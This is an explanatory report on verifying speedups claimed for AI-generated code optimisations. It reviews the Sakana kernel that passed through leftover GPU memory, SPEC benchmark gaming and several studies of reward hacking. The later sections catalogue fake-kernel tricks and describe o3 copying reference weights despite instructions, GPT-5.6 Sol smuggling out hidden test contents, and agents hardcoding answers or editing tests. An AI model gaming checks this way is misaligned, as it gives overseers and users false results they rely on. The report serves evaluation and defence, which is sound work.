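# Verifying speedups claimed for AI-generated code optimisations

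## What a speedup claim asserts, and one that failed

Code optimisation means rewriting a program so that it does the same job in less time. Compilers do some of this automatically, and specialist engineers do much of the rest by hand. In the last few years, developers have also begun giving working programs to large language models, which return new code with a claimed speedup, such as "10× faster". The claimed speedup may be real, but it may also come from a slow point of comparison, a faulty measurement or code that no longer does the job, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

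Much of the work concerns graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of calculations at once and that companies use to train and run neural networks. A kernel is a small program that runs in parallel on a GPU; a typical one multiplies two matrices. Most AI researchers never write kernels and instead use PyTorch, a Python library that supplies ready-made ones for common operations. An engineer who writes a custom kernel in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its GPUs, can sometimes beat the ready-made ones, for instance by doing in one pass through memory what PyTorch does in three. Few people have the skill to do this, but a faster kernel cuts the cost of every training run that uses it. In the newsletter *Import AI 401*, Clark (2025) expected the effect to compound, with better kernels making the next generation of models cheaper to train.

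AI systems can now optimise code at a competitive level. In *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that their University of Washington team took a first, a second and a third place in a contest with 245 submissions. No human wrote or edited any of the team's kernel code. A large claimed speedup is therefore plausible enough to need checking.

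### How an optimising agent works

Most of the systems behind these claims use the same kind of loop. A language model proposes new code. A second program, the harness, compiles the candidate, runs it, compares its output with that of a trusted version (the reference implementation) and times it. The loop feeds the results back to the model and finally keeps the fastest candidate that passed.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI. A model first rewrites a PyTorch operation as a plain function and then translates that function into CUDA. If the kernel fails to compile or returns wrong numbers, the system adds a summary of the error to the next prompt. Once a kernel passes, the system spends ten rounds searching for faster versions. In each round, a group of four language models proposes four new kernels,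 and the harness tests and times them. The next prompt includes up to five correct kernels from earlier rounds, sorted from slowest to fastest so that the model can infer what improved their speed. An archive of past successes supplies examples for new tasks. A finished kernel cost about $15 in model fees and took under two hours.

This loop cannot distinguish a fast kernel from one that only scores as fast. As an invented example, suppose one candidate in a thousand accidentally triggers a flaw in the harness and gets a wildly short time. With 40 candidates per task, the chance of at least one such accident is about 4%, or roughly ten tasks out of 250. In each of those tasks, the false result is selected because no correctly timed kernel can match it. It may also go back into the prompt as the best example so far. The largest speedups in a table of results are therefore the most likely to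 be false. This is usually called reward hacking, a term that does not imply intent and means that the score rises but the thing it was meant to measure does not. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* treats it as a central failure mode of such loops.

### Four assertions in one number

Someone who says a program now runs 10× faster is making four claims, and any one of them can be false even if the other three are true.

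- The new code computes the same function as the old code. A harness can only sample this, by comparing outputs on some inputs and accepting small numerical differences up to a set tolerance.
- The new code takes less time, with all of its work inside the measured interval.
- The old running time belongs to a program that people would actually use. This program, with its settings, is the baseline.
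- The result holds on the inputs that matter to the user, and not just on the one matrix size in the benchmark.

Readers can easily underestimate how much a speedup depends on its baseline. By default PyTorch runs operations one at a time, but a user can add a line that compiles the program first and merges operations where possible. One kernel from the Sakana system, for a common step called layer normalisation, ran 7.84 times as fast as default PyTorch but 0.69 times as fast as compiled PyTorch. The kernel may be correct and honestly timed, but it would still slow down a user who already compiles. PyTorch's *KernelAgent*, which describes a more recent optimising agent, also reports two figures for one system: 2.02× over kernels that an earlier version of the agent had generated, and 1.56× over a default PyTorch baseline. Both figures can be right, but a PyTorch user can judge their potential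 gain only from the second.

The assertions also interact, because code that skips half the computation will run very fast. An outstanding time is therefore weak evidence of good engineering until somebody has checked the output.

### Speedups, percentages and averages

Speedup is the old running time divided by the new running time on the same workload, that is, on the same inputs and calls. A speedup of 2× means half the time, and anything below 1× is a slowdown. The share of running time saved is 1 − 1/speedup:

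| Speedup | Running time saved |
|---|---|
| 1.20× | 16.7% |
| 1.25× | 20% |
| 2× | 50% |
| 10× | 90% |
| 100× | 99% |

"20% faster" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean a 1.20× speedup or 20% less running time, which is a 1.25× speedup. In the lower rows, going from 10× to 100× saves only another 9% of the original running time.

Averages cause more trouble than percentages. Suppose an agent speeds up none of 100 tasks, but one is falsely recorded as a 400× speedup and the other 99 are correctly recorded as 1×. The arithmetic mean is (99 + 400)/100 = 4.99×, and the system will be announced as making code five times faster on average. The geometric mean, which is the hundredth root of the product of all the speedups, is 400^(1/100) = 1.06×. The median is 1×. If every task originally took one second, the total recorded running time falls from 100 seconds to just over 99.

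The geometric mean is better for averaging ratios, since a doubling of speed on one task and a halving on another average to 1× rather than 1.25×. But ten false results of 400× among the hundred tasks would still lift it to 1.82×, and a baseline ten times slower than it should be on every task would make it ten times too high. In *Auto-research with codex*, sankalp claims a kernel 232 times faster than the baseline in a contest that ranked correct entries by the geometric mean of their running times across matrix sizes. A slower baseline would raise the 232× figure without changing the entry's rank.

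Leaving out the failures is another way to raise an average. The Sakana system reached a median speedup of 1.34× over all 250 tasks and 1.52× over the 186 tasks on which it at least matched PyTorch. The paper's abstract includes only the 1.52× figure.

### The AI CUDA Engineer, February 2025

Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer on 20 February 2025, claiming speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. Trade coverage such as *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) repeated the claim. On the project page, Lange and colleagues reported larger speedups of 381× for instance normalisation and 147× for multiplying lower-triangular matrices (matrices with only zeros above the diagonal). The same page gave a median speedup of 1.34×. These figures alone gave some reason for doubt, because if a system's typical gain is about a third and its best is several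 hundredfold, either it found something extraordinary in a few places or those gains were measured wrongly.

The failed speedup claim was a measurement problem. An outside user on X ran a kernel with a listed speedup of about 150× and found it about three times slower than PyTorch, so the published figure was off by a factor of roughly 450. Readers then found that the kernel passed the correctness check when it ran after PyTorch but failed when it ran first.

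Order should make no difference to a program that computes its own answer. It made a difference here because of how PyTorch manages memory:

1. The harness ran the PyTorch version, which left the correct answer, or a copy of it, in a block of GPU memory that then became free.
2. The new kernel asked for a block of the same size to hold its output. The request it used reserves memory without clearing it, and PyTorch tends to reuse a block that has just become free.
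3. The kernel left some or all of that block untouched, so the old answer was still there.
4. The harness compared the block with the reference output, found a match and recorded a pass, along with the very short time of a kernel that had skipped the work.

The claim that the code computes the same function was false, which is why its measured time was so short. This kind of flaw was already known. Six days before Sakana's announcement, METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) had described it on the same benchmark. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had inspected its results by hand and discarded one that was "way too fast", which it attributed to the same kind of memory reuse. Lange and colleagues instead used the benchmark's tasks unchanged and relied on sanity checks of their top kernels. They did release the kernels' code, which let outsiders find the error quickly.

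Sakana corrected itself within days. Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, a page of collected notes, preserves the company's statement under the date 22 February. In it, Sakana thanked the X user @main_horse for testing the kernels and acknowledged a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" and further exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company said it had since hardened the harness, apologised, and promised a revision. According to a Nikkei Asia headline preserved in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, the chief executive expected the corrected gains to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or 1.1× to 2× in the terms used above.

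The amended paper supports him on the two most striking claims. Its chart shows a 4.13× speedup for instance normalisation, compared with 381× on the project page. The speedup for lower-triangular multiplication, previously 147×, now ranges from 0.44× to 4.41× depending on the search settings. The medians are the same in the paper and on the project page. This could be because only a few kernels were false, since a few extreme values barely affect a median, or because nobody recalculated the medians. The abstract still claims gains of 50× and more for multiplication by a diagonal matrix and for certain fused 3D convolutions.

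### What a stricter harness left standing

Those remaining 50× claims had failed by the end of the year. In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which introduced a new harness, robust-kbench, and criticised KernelBench, the benchmark they had used before. KernelBench is a public set of 250 PyTorch tasks, and it tests each kernel on a single input configuration.

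They first screened the 200 simpler tasks for defects. They excluded tasks whose outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01, because a kernel that returns only zeros can pass a loose tolerance on them. They also excluded tasks whose output hardly changes when the input does, and used a language model to identify tasks whose PyTorch version does needless work. According to their tables, 88 of the 200 tasks had at least one defect. Without those tasks, the system's average speedup fell from 3.13× to 1.49×. If both figures are arithmetic means over all the tasks in each set, the excluded tasks must have averaged about 5.2×.

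Two of their examples show that a kernel can produce correct output and still get a huge speedup from a defective task. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix just scales each row of the other matrix, but the benchmark's PyTorch version builds the full diagonal matrix, zeros included, and multiplies by that. The 51× kernel scales the rows directly, as a properly written PyTorch version would, so the figure mostly reflects a bad baseline. The other example, at 123.6×, is a chain of operations that includes a softmax, which rescales a list of numbers so that they sum to one. In this task the list has one entry, so the softmax always returns 1 and the final output is a constant. The kernel just writes that constant, which is correct for the task as posed, but nobody needs to run such a task. Both operations had been among the highlights of the February paper, and all four of that paper's highlighted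 kernels for fused operations belong to tasks on the September exclusion list.

The new harness changed the tests as well as the tasks. A kernel's output must match PyTorch's across several input sizes, weight-initialisation methods and random seeds, to within 0.00001 in both absolute and relative terms. The harness discards 25 warm-up runs and averages the times of the next 2,000. It also covers the backward pass, the part of training that computes how to adjust the network's weights, whereas the February system handled only the forward pass. The loop now proposes eight kernels per round, and language models screen them for likely errors before the best four run on a GPU.

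On the new tasks Lange and colleagues report gains of up to 2.5× in the forward pass and smaller ones in the backward pass. Their appendix is less tidy than that, with some forward kernels above 2.5×, and it is more informative because it has both baselines. These are five of its twelve kernels, all for the forward pass on an Nvidia H100:

| Kernel | Speedup over default PyTorch | Speedup over compiled PyTorch |
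|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 12.52× | 0.18× |
| RMS normalisation (Llama) | 3.93× | 2.39× |
| ResNet block | 2.49× | 2.59× |
| Feed-forward block (Llama) | 1.00× | 1.02× |
| Cross-entropy (MNIST) | 0.91× | 24.87× |

The layer-normalisation kernel takes more than five times as long as compiled PyTorch. Compiling does not always make PyTorch faster, however. On the cross-entropy task it made PyTorch about 27 times slower, so a comparison with only the compiled version could show a 25× speedup for a kernel that is slower than default PyTorch. The fair comparison is with whichever version is faster on each task. Over all twelve kernels, the geometric mean speedup is about 2.0× over default PyTorch and about 1.3× over the faster of the two versions.

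Some real speedup remained, close to what Ha had predicted in February, but it applies less widely than an average suggests. The search had tuned each kernel's speed on one input configuration. On input sizes not used in the search, the layer-normalisation kernel and one other lost part of their advantage, while the ResNet block kept its advantage. The ResNet block's speedup did fall, from 2.49× on the H100 to 1.34× on a consumer card, the RTX 4090. The company made all of these measurements on its own harness, so they call for some caution given the history, although the code is public.

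### The order of checks

One false assertion is enough to sink a claim, so a reviewer can stop at the first failure. That makes it sensible to start with whatever costs least:

1. Work out the least time the hardware needs for the job and compare it with the claimed time.
2. Ask what the baseline was, and how much of the whole program's running time the optimised part accounts for.
3. Repeat the timing, preferably on another machine.
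4. Look for work that the code does outside the measured interval.
5. Run the code on inputs and sizes that the optimiser never saw, to expose hardcoded answers and ordinary bugs.
6. Where the tools allow it, prove that the old and new code are equivalent.
7. Have someone read the change closely.

The first check is to divide the data a kernel must read by its claimed running time and compare the result with the chip's memory bandwidth. This takes a few minutes and no GPU. *The kernels that were there*, by kyrieblunders, describes a benchmark that timed a kernel at 2.5 microseconds, which implied a read rate of 27 terabytes per second, roughly 50 times what the chip's memory could deliver. The benchmark had timed an empty run. The correctness test missed this because warm-up runs had left the right answer in the output memory, much as in the Sakana case.

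Reviewers should order checks by the time each takes relative to its chance of rejecting a claim, since a quick check that never rejects anything wastes time. Suppose a five-minute calculation rejects 20% of claims and a five-hour series of tests rejects 40%. A reviewer who calculates first spends an average of 5 + 0.8 × 300 = 245 minutes per claim, while one who tests first spends 300 + 0.6 × 5 = 303. A reviewer who suspects a particular flaw should run the check for it earlier. For the Sakana kernel, the decisive test was swapping the order of the two programs, which takes about a minute.

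## How often AI agents game the measurements they optimise

Speedup claims need more checking if they are often false. People were tuning software to benchmarks long before language models could write code. One recent case is a good starting point because its rules, results and ruling are all public.

### The Intel compiler and SPEC

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a non-profit body whose benchmarks computer makers use to compare their machines. Its SPECspeed 2017 Integer suite times ten programs drawn from real applications. Makers normally may not change the programs' source code, but they choose the compiler that turns it into machine instructions. In February 2024, SPEC attached a notice to thousands of published results, mostly for servers with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon chips. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*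 puts the number at over 2,500, and Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* at over 2,600.

In a notice on the result *Lenovo Global Technology ThinkSystem SR860 V3* (2023), SPEC rules that Intel's compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up one program, xalancbmk, by a transformation with "narrow applicability". The same notice appears on a Dell result from eight months earlier, which used an older version of the compiler (SPEC, 2022). SPEC will no longer publish results that use this optimisation, but it has left the old ones in its database.

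Of the four assertions in a speedup claim, only the last failed, because the gain did not carry over to the programs a buyer of the server would run. SPEC did not say that the program's output was wrong or that anyone had misreported a time.

The effect on the overall integer score was small. Phoronix estimated that the optimisation could add 9%, according to Tom's Hardware. The score is the geometric mean of ten programs' ratios, so for one program to raise it by 9%, that program must run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09^10). On the Lenovo server, xalancbmk has the highest ratio, at 30.8, compared with an overall score of 15.2. If the 9% estimate applies to this server, xalancbmk's ratio without the optimisation would have been about 13 and the overall score 13.9.

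Outsiders could see the anomaly once the compiler changed. ServeTheHome compared a flagged result with one from a newer, faster Intel chip, tested using a compiler that no longer had the optimisation. The newer chip was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on xalancbmk.

SPEC's run rules (2020) already required optimisations to improve performance for a class of programs larger than the suite, though SPEC conceded that it is sometimes hard to tell which ones do. SPEC employed no independent auditor and assumed that testers were honest. Results go through peer review before SPEC publishes them, and thousands of these passed. So a fixed public test and a commercial reason to score well on it were enough to produce gaming without any AI. An optimising agent works under similar conditions and can try far more candidates.

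### How search selects loopholes

An optimising loop keeps any false result that outscores the genuine ones, so longer searches should produce more false gains. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop study, tested this by analysing thousands of runs, with three frontier models in five agent configurations. The agents optimised against a set of evaluations they could see, and the researchers then checked each result on tasks they had held back.

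*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports that the rate of reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100. If every step carried the same independent risk, the first figure would imply a risk of about 3% per step, and 95% of runs would have involved reward hacking by step 100. The actual rise was smaller, probably because some tasks offer an easy loophole and others offer few or none, in which case the quality of the task and its harness matters as well as the length of the search.

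Across the experiments, 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithmic problems, improved the public score without improving performance on the held-back tasks. These figures use a broad definition of reward hacking, which includes a kernel tuned to the public inputs without any trick if its gain disappears elsewhere. That definition is arguably right for someone deciding whether to install the kernel, but it makes the figures weak evidence of how often agents exploit a bug in the harness.

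The study also tried asking the agent to criticise its own work, either at random moments or after a sudden jump in the public score. In some cases this cut the KernelBench rate by 17 to 19 percentage points. On ALE-Bench it did not consistently reduce the rate, and in some settings the rate went up.

### How training reinforces them

Unlike search, reinforcement learning changes the model. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If the scoring program fails to catch a trick, training can therefore lead the model to use it regularly.

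Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write CUDA kernels and explain when gaming is most likely. An incorrect kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speedup. In the simpler of their two training methods, the model makes 16 attempts at each task. The training program subtracts the average of the 16 scores from each score and divides by their standard deviation to set how strongly it reinforces that attempt.

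Suppose a task is too hard for the model, and 15 of the 16 attempts fail. The other attempt calls the PyTorch code that it should have replaced, so it passes, runs at 1× and scores 1.3. After the adjustment its value is about 3.9, and it is the only attempt that training reinforces. If eight of the failures had instead been genuine kernels that also ran at 1×, the fake's adjusted value would be about 0.9, and each genuine kernel would receive the same reinforcement. The fake is reinforced more strongly in the first case because no genuine kernel passed.

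Baronio and colleagues saw a small, 7-billion-parameter model game its reward. It often copied the PyTorch reference, inherited its method, or wrapped it in error-handling code. They switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, which could earn some reward without such shortcuts. But on tasks that call for merging several operations into one kernel, it merged the trivial ones and left the computationally intensive convolution to PyTorch. They then added a format check that gives no reward to any answer containing PyTorch's functional operators.

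A much stronger starting model did not remove the problem either. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, describe how the company Makora trained OpenAI's GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a language for GPU programming. They list six kinds of fake kernel:

| Kind | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the PyTorch operation directly |
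| Identity kernel | Calls the PyTorch operation, then uses a custom kernel to copy the result |
| No-op kernel | Uses custom kernels to add zeros or multiply by ones |
| Unused output | Runs a custom kernel and ignores its result |
| Ghost optimisation | Puts the custom kernel in a branch that never runs |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a custom kernel and never calls it |

Their reward formula can favour such code. A correct kernel receives 1/(1 + e^−(speedup − 0.8)), where the speedup is relative to compiled PyTorch, and an incorrect one receives 0. Without any further check, a fake that matched compiled PyTorch would receive 0.55. A real kernel twice as fast would receive 0.77, but a bug would reduce that to 0. Before the training, GPT-5 beat compiled PyTorch on only 14.8% of problems in a single attempt, so faking would often have had the higher expected reward.

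PyTorch typically still does the computation in these fake kernels, so the output is correct and the speedup is usually close to 1× or below it. A hardware-limit calculation will therefore not reject them. They inflate a system's count of correct kernels, which matters when a company advertises that its system solves nearly every task, but they don't affect its record speedups.

Tehrani and colleagues use two defences, and code that fails either should receive no reward. The first is a program that follows every name from the code's entry point and rejects the code if it reaches no custom kernel. This should catch a forgotten kernel or a plain call to PyTorch. It would miss a ghost optimisation, because the kernel's name still appears in the dead branch, and it would also miss tricks that run a pointless kernel. To catch these, they use a second copy of GPT-5 as a judge, with a prompt that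 describes the known tricks.

### Cheating on long tasks

Agents also game measurements on longer tasks outside kernel writing. In one task from RE-Bench, METR's research-engineering benchmark, the agent must speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model while keeping the resulting weights close to those of a reference model. An agent can score extremely well by copying the reference weights instead of training. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 gamed this task in almost every run.

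A software engineer later repeated the experiment as a one-week course project, using a language model to judge each transcript. The judge flagged all 10 runs for cheating. Telling o3 explicitly that it could not just copy the reference model did not reduce the count, and neither did longer and clearer instructions. Adding one sentence that threatened disqualification for cheating reduced it to 3 out of 10. When the engineer instead rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague, o3 went back to cheating.

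Each condition had only ten runs, but if the added sentence had no effect, a split as uneven as 10 against 3 would occur in only about one experiment in 300. The engineer tried several wordings, which weakens this evidence somewhat, and had tested the judge on only a few examples. Still, one sentence in a prompt may have moved the rate by 70 percentage points, so a rate measured under one prompt is a poor guide to the rate under another.

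METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the treatment of cheating can change a headline number. METR reports a 50% time horizon, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what was in the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

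| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them robust. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which suggests that much of the cheating was on hard tasks, as expected from the training mechanism. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

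An average speedup also depends on how the developer treats false results. In an invented example of ten tasks, seven have a real speedup of 1.3× and three have a false one of 50×. The geometric mean is 3.9× with the false results left in, 1.3× with those tasks dropped, and 1.2× with each of them counted as 1×. To interpret the average, a reader needs to know which rule the developer used and how thoroughly anyone checked for false results.

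### When the task is ambiguous

Some of what researchers flag as gaming may be a reasonable response to a badly written task. The best evidence on this comes from *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and made cheating easy. Each agent could read and edit everything in its working folder, which held the problem, a blank solution, a file of visible tests with their answers, and the script that ran the tests. The researchers held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent. They also checked for edits to the test files, had language models judge the solutions, and reviewed flagged cases by hand.

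Nine of the problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. One problem is to find any pair of numbers that meets a condition. For the input 1, any positive integer paired with 1 qualifies, but the test accepts only 20250126 and 1, which a program would produce only by luck unless it was written to pass that test.

| Agent | Hardcoded answers or altered tests, 145 clear problems | Hardcoded answers, 9 ambiguous problems |
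|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) | 0.7% | 22.2% |

The right-hand column covers only nine problems, so each one shifts the result by 11 percentage points and the figures are rough, but the gap is still very wide. Gabor and colleagues say it is debatable what an agent should do when a correct solution cannot pass the tests. An agent that hardcodes the one accepted answer has arguably done what the tests require, although telling the user that the test is broken would be more helpful.

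Ambiguity can't explain all of the gaming. The o3 runs kept copying after an explicit instruction not to, and an agent that writes a program to smuggle out the contents of hidden tests hasn't misread the task. Many other cases are less clear. On the clear problems, Claude Code gave what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions 20.7% of the time, such as code that solves small inputs properly and prints 0 for every large one. They did not count these as reward hacking, since such code may be a best effort at a problem the agent could not solve. Whatever the reason for it, such code in an optimisation would run fast but give wrong results.

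On the clear problems, six of Claude Code's solutions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Manual review classed one of the six as reward hacking, three as heuristic solutions or other lesser misbehaviour, and two as honest attempts with an ordinary flaw. Three other heuristic solutions passed the hidden tests too, because those tests came from the same poor selection of inputs as the visible ones. Hiding tests from an agent helps only if they cover cases that the visible tests miss.

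### Real gains that the agent copied

An agent can also deliver code that is correct and fast because it found somebody else's solution. METR counts this as cheating too, as in one task where GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

Agents can game benchmarks of performance patches that reuse old improvements to open-source projects. Suppose the benchmark's designers roll a repository back to the day before an engineer made a function five times faster, then ask an agent to speed up that function. If the later version is still in the repository's history, the agent can find the engineer's patch and submit it. The patch will pass the hardware calculation, the timing and every correctness test, because the speedup is real.

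Copying a solution matters little to a maintainer deciding whether to accept the patch, but it matters a lot to a company deciding whether to buy the agent. If an agent speeds up 50 of 100 benchmark tasks but copied 30 of the solutions, the company should expect closer to 20 successes per 100 on its own private code, where there is nothing to copy. Evaluators can delete the repository's later history and cut off network access, so that the agent can't look up the solutions, and then run it again. Comparing its patches with the published ones will also catch close copies, but not reworded ones.

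### From published rates to a starting suspicion

The rates in these studies run from under 1% to 100%, and most of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted:

| Study | What counts as gaming | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, KernelBench | Public score rises, held-back tasks show no gain | 73.8% of optimisations |
| The same study, ALE-Bench | The same | 46.8% of optimisations |
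| The one-week o3 project | A model judge finds that the run broke the task's intent | 10 of 10 runs, or 3 of 10 with a warning |
| Gabor and colleagues, clear problems | Hardcoded answers or altered tests, after review by hand | 0.7% to 2.1% of problems |

The agents' opportunities to game the measurements also differed. The o3 project used a task the engineer had picked because it was the easiest to game. Gabor and colleagues gave each agent ten minutes, while agents in the workshop study could take up to 100 steps to improve a score. Only the workshop study and the o3 project involved making code faster. Averaging these numbers would therefore be misleading, as would concluding from them that one model is more honest than another.

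Trends over time are also hard to interpret. Gabor and colleagues found less reward hacking in Anthropic's more capable reasoning models, but they used a fixed set of problems and could not rule out that the behaviour had moved to harder tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's record on METR's longer tasks is consistent with that possibility.

The studies are more useful for identifying which claims to distrust. Suspicion should be high when an agent spent many steps optimising a score it could see, on a task where legitimate gains are hard to find. It can be much lower for a single edit to a clearly specified program, checked by tests the agent could not change.

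The estimate also depends on the size of the claimed speedup. Suppose, in another invented example, that 250 of a system's 1,000 kernels have false speedups, and that 30% of the false ones but only 3% of the real ones show more than 10×. That gives 75 false kernels and about 23 real ones above 10×, so a claim above 10× has a 77% chance of being false. Below 10× the chance is 19%, but that group contains 175 of the 250 false results, so checking only the claims above 10× would miss most of them.

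## First checks: hardware limits, a fair baseline and the share of the whole program

A reviewer can reject some speedup claims, and scale down many others, without running any code. The reviewer needs a few figures from the chip's specification, the old program's settings, and a profile showing where the whole program spends its time.

### The least time the hardware needs

To run a kernel, a GPU has to do arithmetic and move data between its memory and its calculating units. The chip's specification gives a maximum rate for each. Since a GPU can do both at once, whichever takes longer sets the least possible running time, which engineers call the speed-of-light bound:

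least time = max(operations / peak compute rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, calculates this for multiplying two 4096×4096 matrices on an Nvidia H100 in BF16, a 16-bit number format that AI models often use.

1. Each entry of the result is a sum of 4,096 products, which takes about 4,096 multiplications and as many additions. The result has 4,096² entries, so the total is 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion operations.
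2. The H100 performs at most about 990 trillion BF16 operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.14 milliseconds.
3. The kernel has to read two matrices and write one. At two bytes per number, that is 3 × 4,096² × 2, or about 100 million bytes.
4. The H100's memory moves at most about 3.35 terabytes per second, so the data takes at least 0.03 milliseconds.
5. The larger of the two times is 0.14 milliseconds, and any faster reported time signals an error.

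The bound also caps the speedup. If PyTorch took 0.2 milliseconds for this multiplication (an invented figure), no kernel that does the same arithmetic could be more than about 1.4× as fast, so a claimed 10× speedup could be rejected immediately.

Real kernels take longer than the bound, which assumes that the chip calculates at its peak rate throughout, that starting the kernel takes no time and that each number is moved from memory only once. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab therefore advises looking closely even at a kernel that only just reaches the bound.

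Reviewers should use peak rates in this calculation, because a more realistic rate can raise false alarms. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, estimated the time for the training step that updates a model's 14.7 billion weights. At 6 bytes per weight, the step moves 88 gigabytes, which takes 59 milliseconds at an assumed 1.5 terabytes per second. They measured 56 milliseconds, which was valid because the memory was slightly faster than they had assumed. The estimate still showed that the step already runs close to the memory's limit, leaving little to gain.

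Two false softmax kernels from the same study show which errors the bound can detect. The first scored 283×. Its input holds 4,096 × 393,216 two-byte numbers, so reading them and writing the result moves 6.4 gigabytes. The Nvidia A100 in the test needs at least 3.2 milliseconds for that, so a true 283× speedup would mean that the baseline had taken at least 0.9 seconds. The kernel had written only 0.3% of its output. The second kernel applied softmax to short pieces of each row instead of the whole row and scored 1.74×. The bound doesn't rule out that score, which is plausible for code that moves all the data, and Agarwal and colleagues took it for their best result for two days.

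Very short jobs are also hard to check this way. Dozens of the original KernelBench tasks ran for microseconds, and much of that measured time went on starting the kernel, so even a kernel that does nothing can take longer than the bound. The v0.1 update enlarged the inputs so that tasks in the first two levels should take 1 to 15 milliseconds. For example, ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

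### Automating the bound

Working out bounds by hand is practical for one kernel but slow for hundreds. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia automates it for a benchmark of 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. A tool called SOLAR runs the PyTorch program, records each operation with the sizes of its inputs, and translates the operations into a common notation that makes the arithmetic and data easy to count. If an operation is unfamiliar, a language model writes the translation and SOLAR compares the translation's output with PyTorch's. SOLAR then applies the formula above, counting only the data that would have to move if one kernel did everything.

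The benchmark converts the bound into a score between 0 and 1:

SOL score = 1 / (1 + (kernel time − bound) / (baseline time − bound))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. If the baseline takes 100 milliseconds and the kernel takes 75, the speedup is 1.33×. That kernel scores 0.67 if the bound is 50 milliseconds, but only 0.58 if the bound is 5 milliseconds, because most of the possible gain then remains.

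When a kernel's time falls below the bound, Lin and colleagues audit the kernel for reward hacking and review the bound, since either could be wrong.

Nvidia's own agent wrote solutions to all 235 problems. A solution's speedup over PyTorch was almost unrelated to how close its running time came to the bound (correlation 0.10). A solution can run ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the least possible time. The median score was 0.732, so by the formula the typical solution closed about 63% of the gap between PyTorch and the bound.

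### When a time below the bound is honest

The bound counts the operations of one algorithm, and a better one may need fewer. The count of 2 × 4,096³ in the example assumes ordinary matrix multiplication. Strassen's algorithm of 1969 needs seven multiplications instead of the usual eight, and can repeat the saving on smaller and smaller blocks.

Structure in the data can save much more work. SOLAR calculates its bound from the shapes of the inputs, not their values, so the bound stays the same even if half of a matrix is zeros. One kernel verified by Agarwal and colleagues multiplies upper-triangular matrices and writes only the upper half of the result, whereas PyTorch computes the full product and then sets the lower half to zero. For large matrices, multiplying two upper-triangular matrices needs about a sixth of the ordinary arithmetic, so a compute bound based on shapes alone would be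 about six times too high. The kernel's shortcut is legitimate because the task guarantees the zeros, but it would be hardcoding if they only happened to appear in the test data.

A kernel that computes in 16 bits can beat a performance bound calculated for 32 bits, but the speedup is invalid if the task requires 32-bit precision. Lin and colleagues found this exploit more often than any other, in 259 kernels (6.4% of the agents' submissions).

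### TF32 and the KernelBench baseline

Number formats can also distort the baseline. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have had a mode called TF32 since 2020, which rounds 32-bit floating-point (float32) inputs to fewer digits so that fast matrix units called Tensor Cores can multiply them. It makes large multiplications up to eight times faster, usually with a negligible loss of accuracy in neural networks. A user can switch TF32 on with one line of code, but *Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) notes that PyTorch's default precision setting is "highest", which leaves TF32 off and multiplies float32 numbers at full precision.

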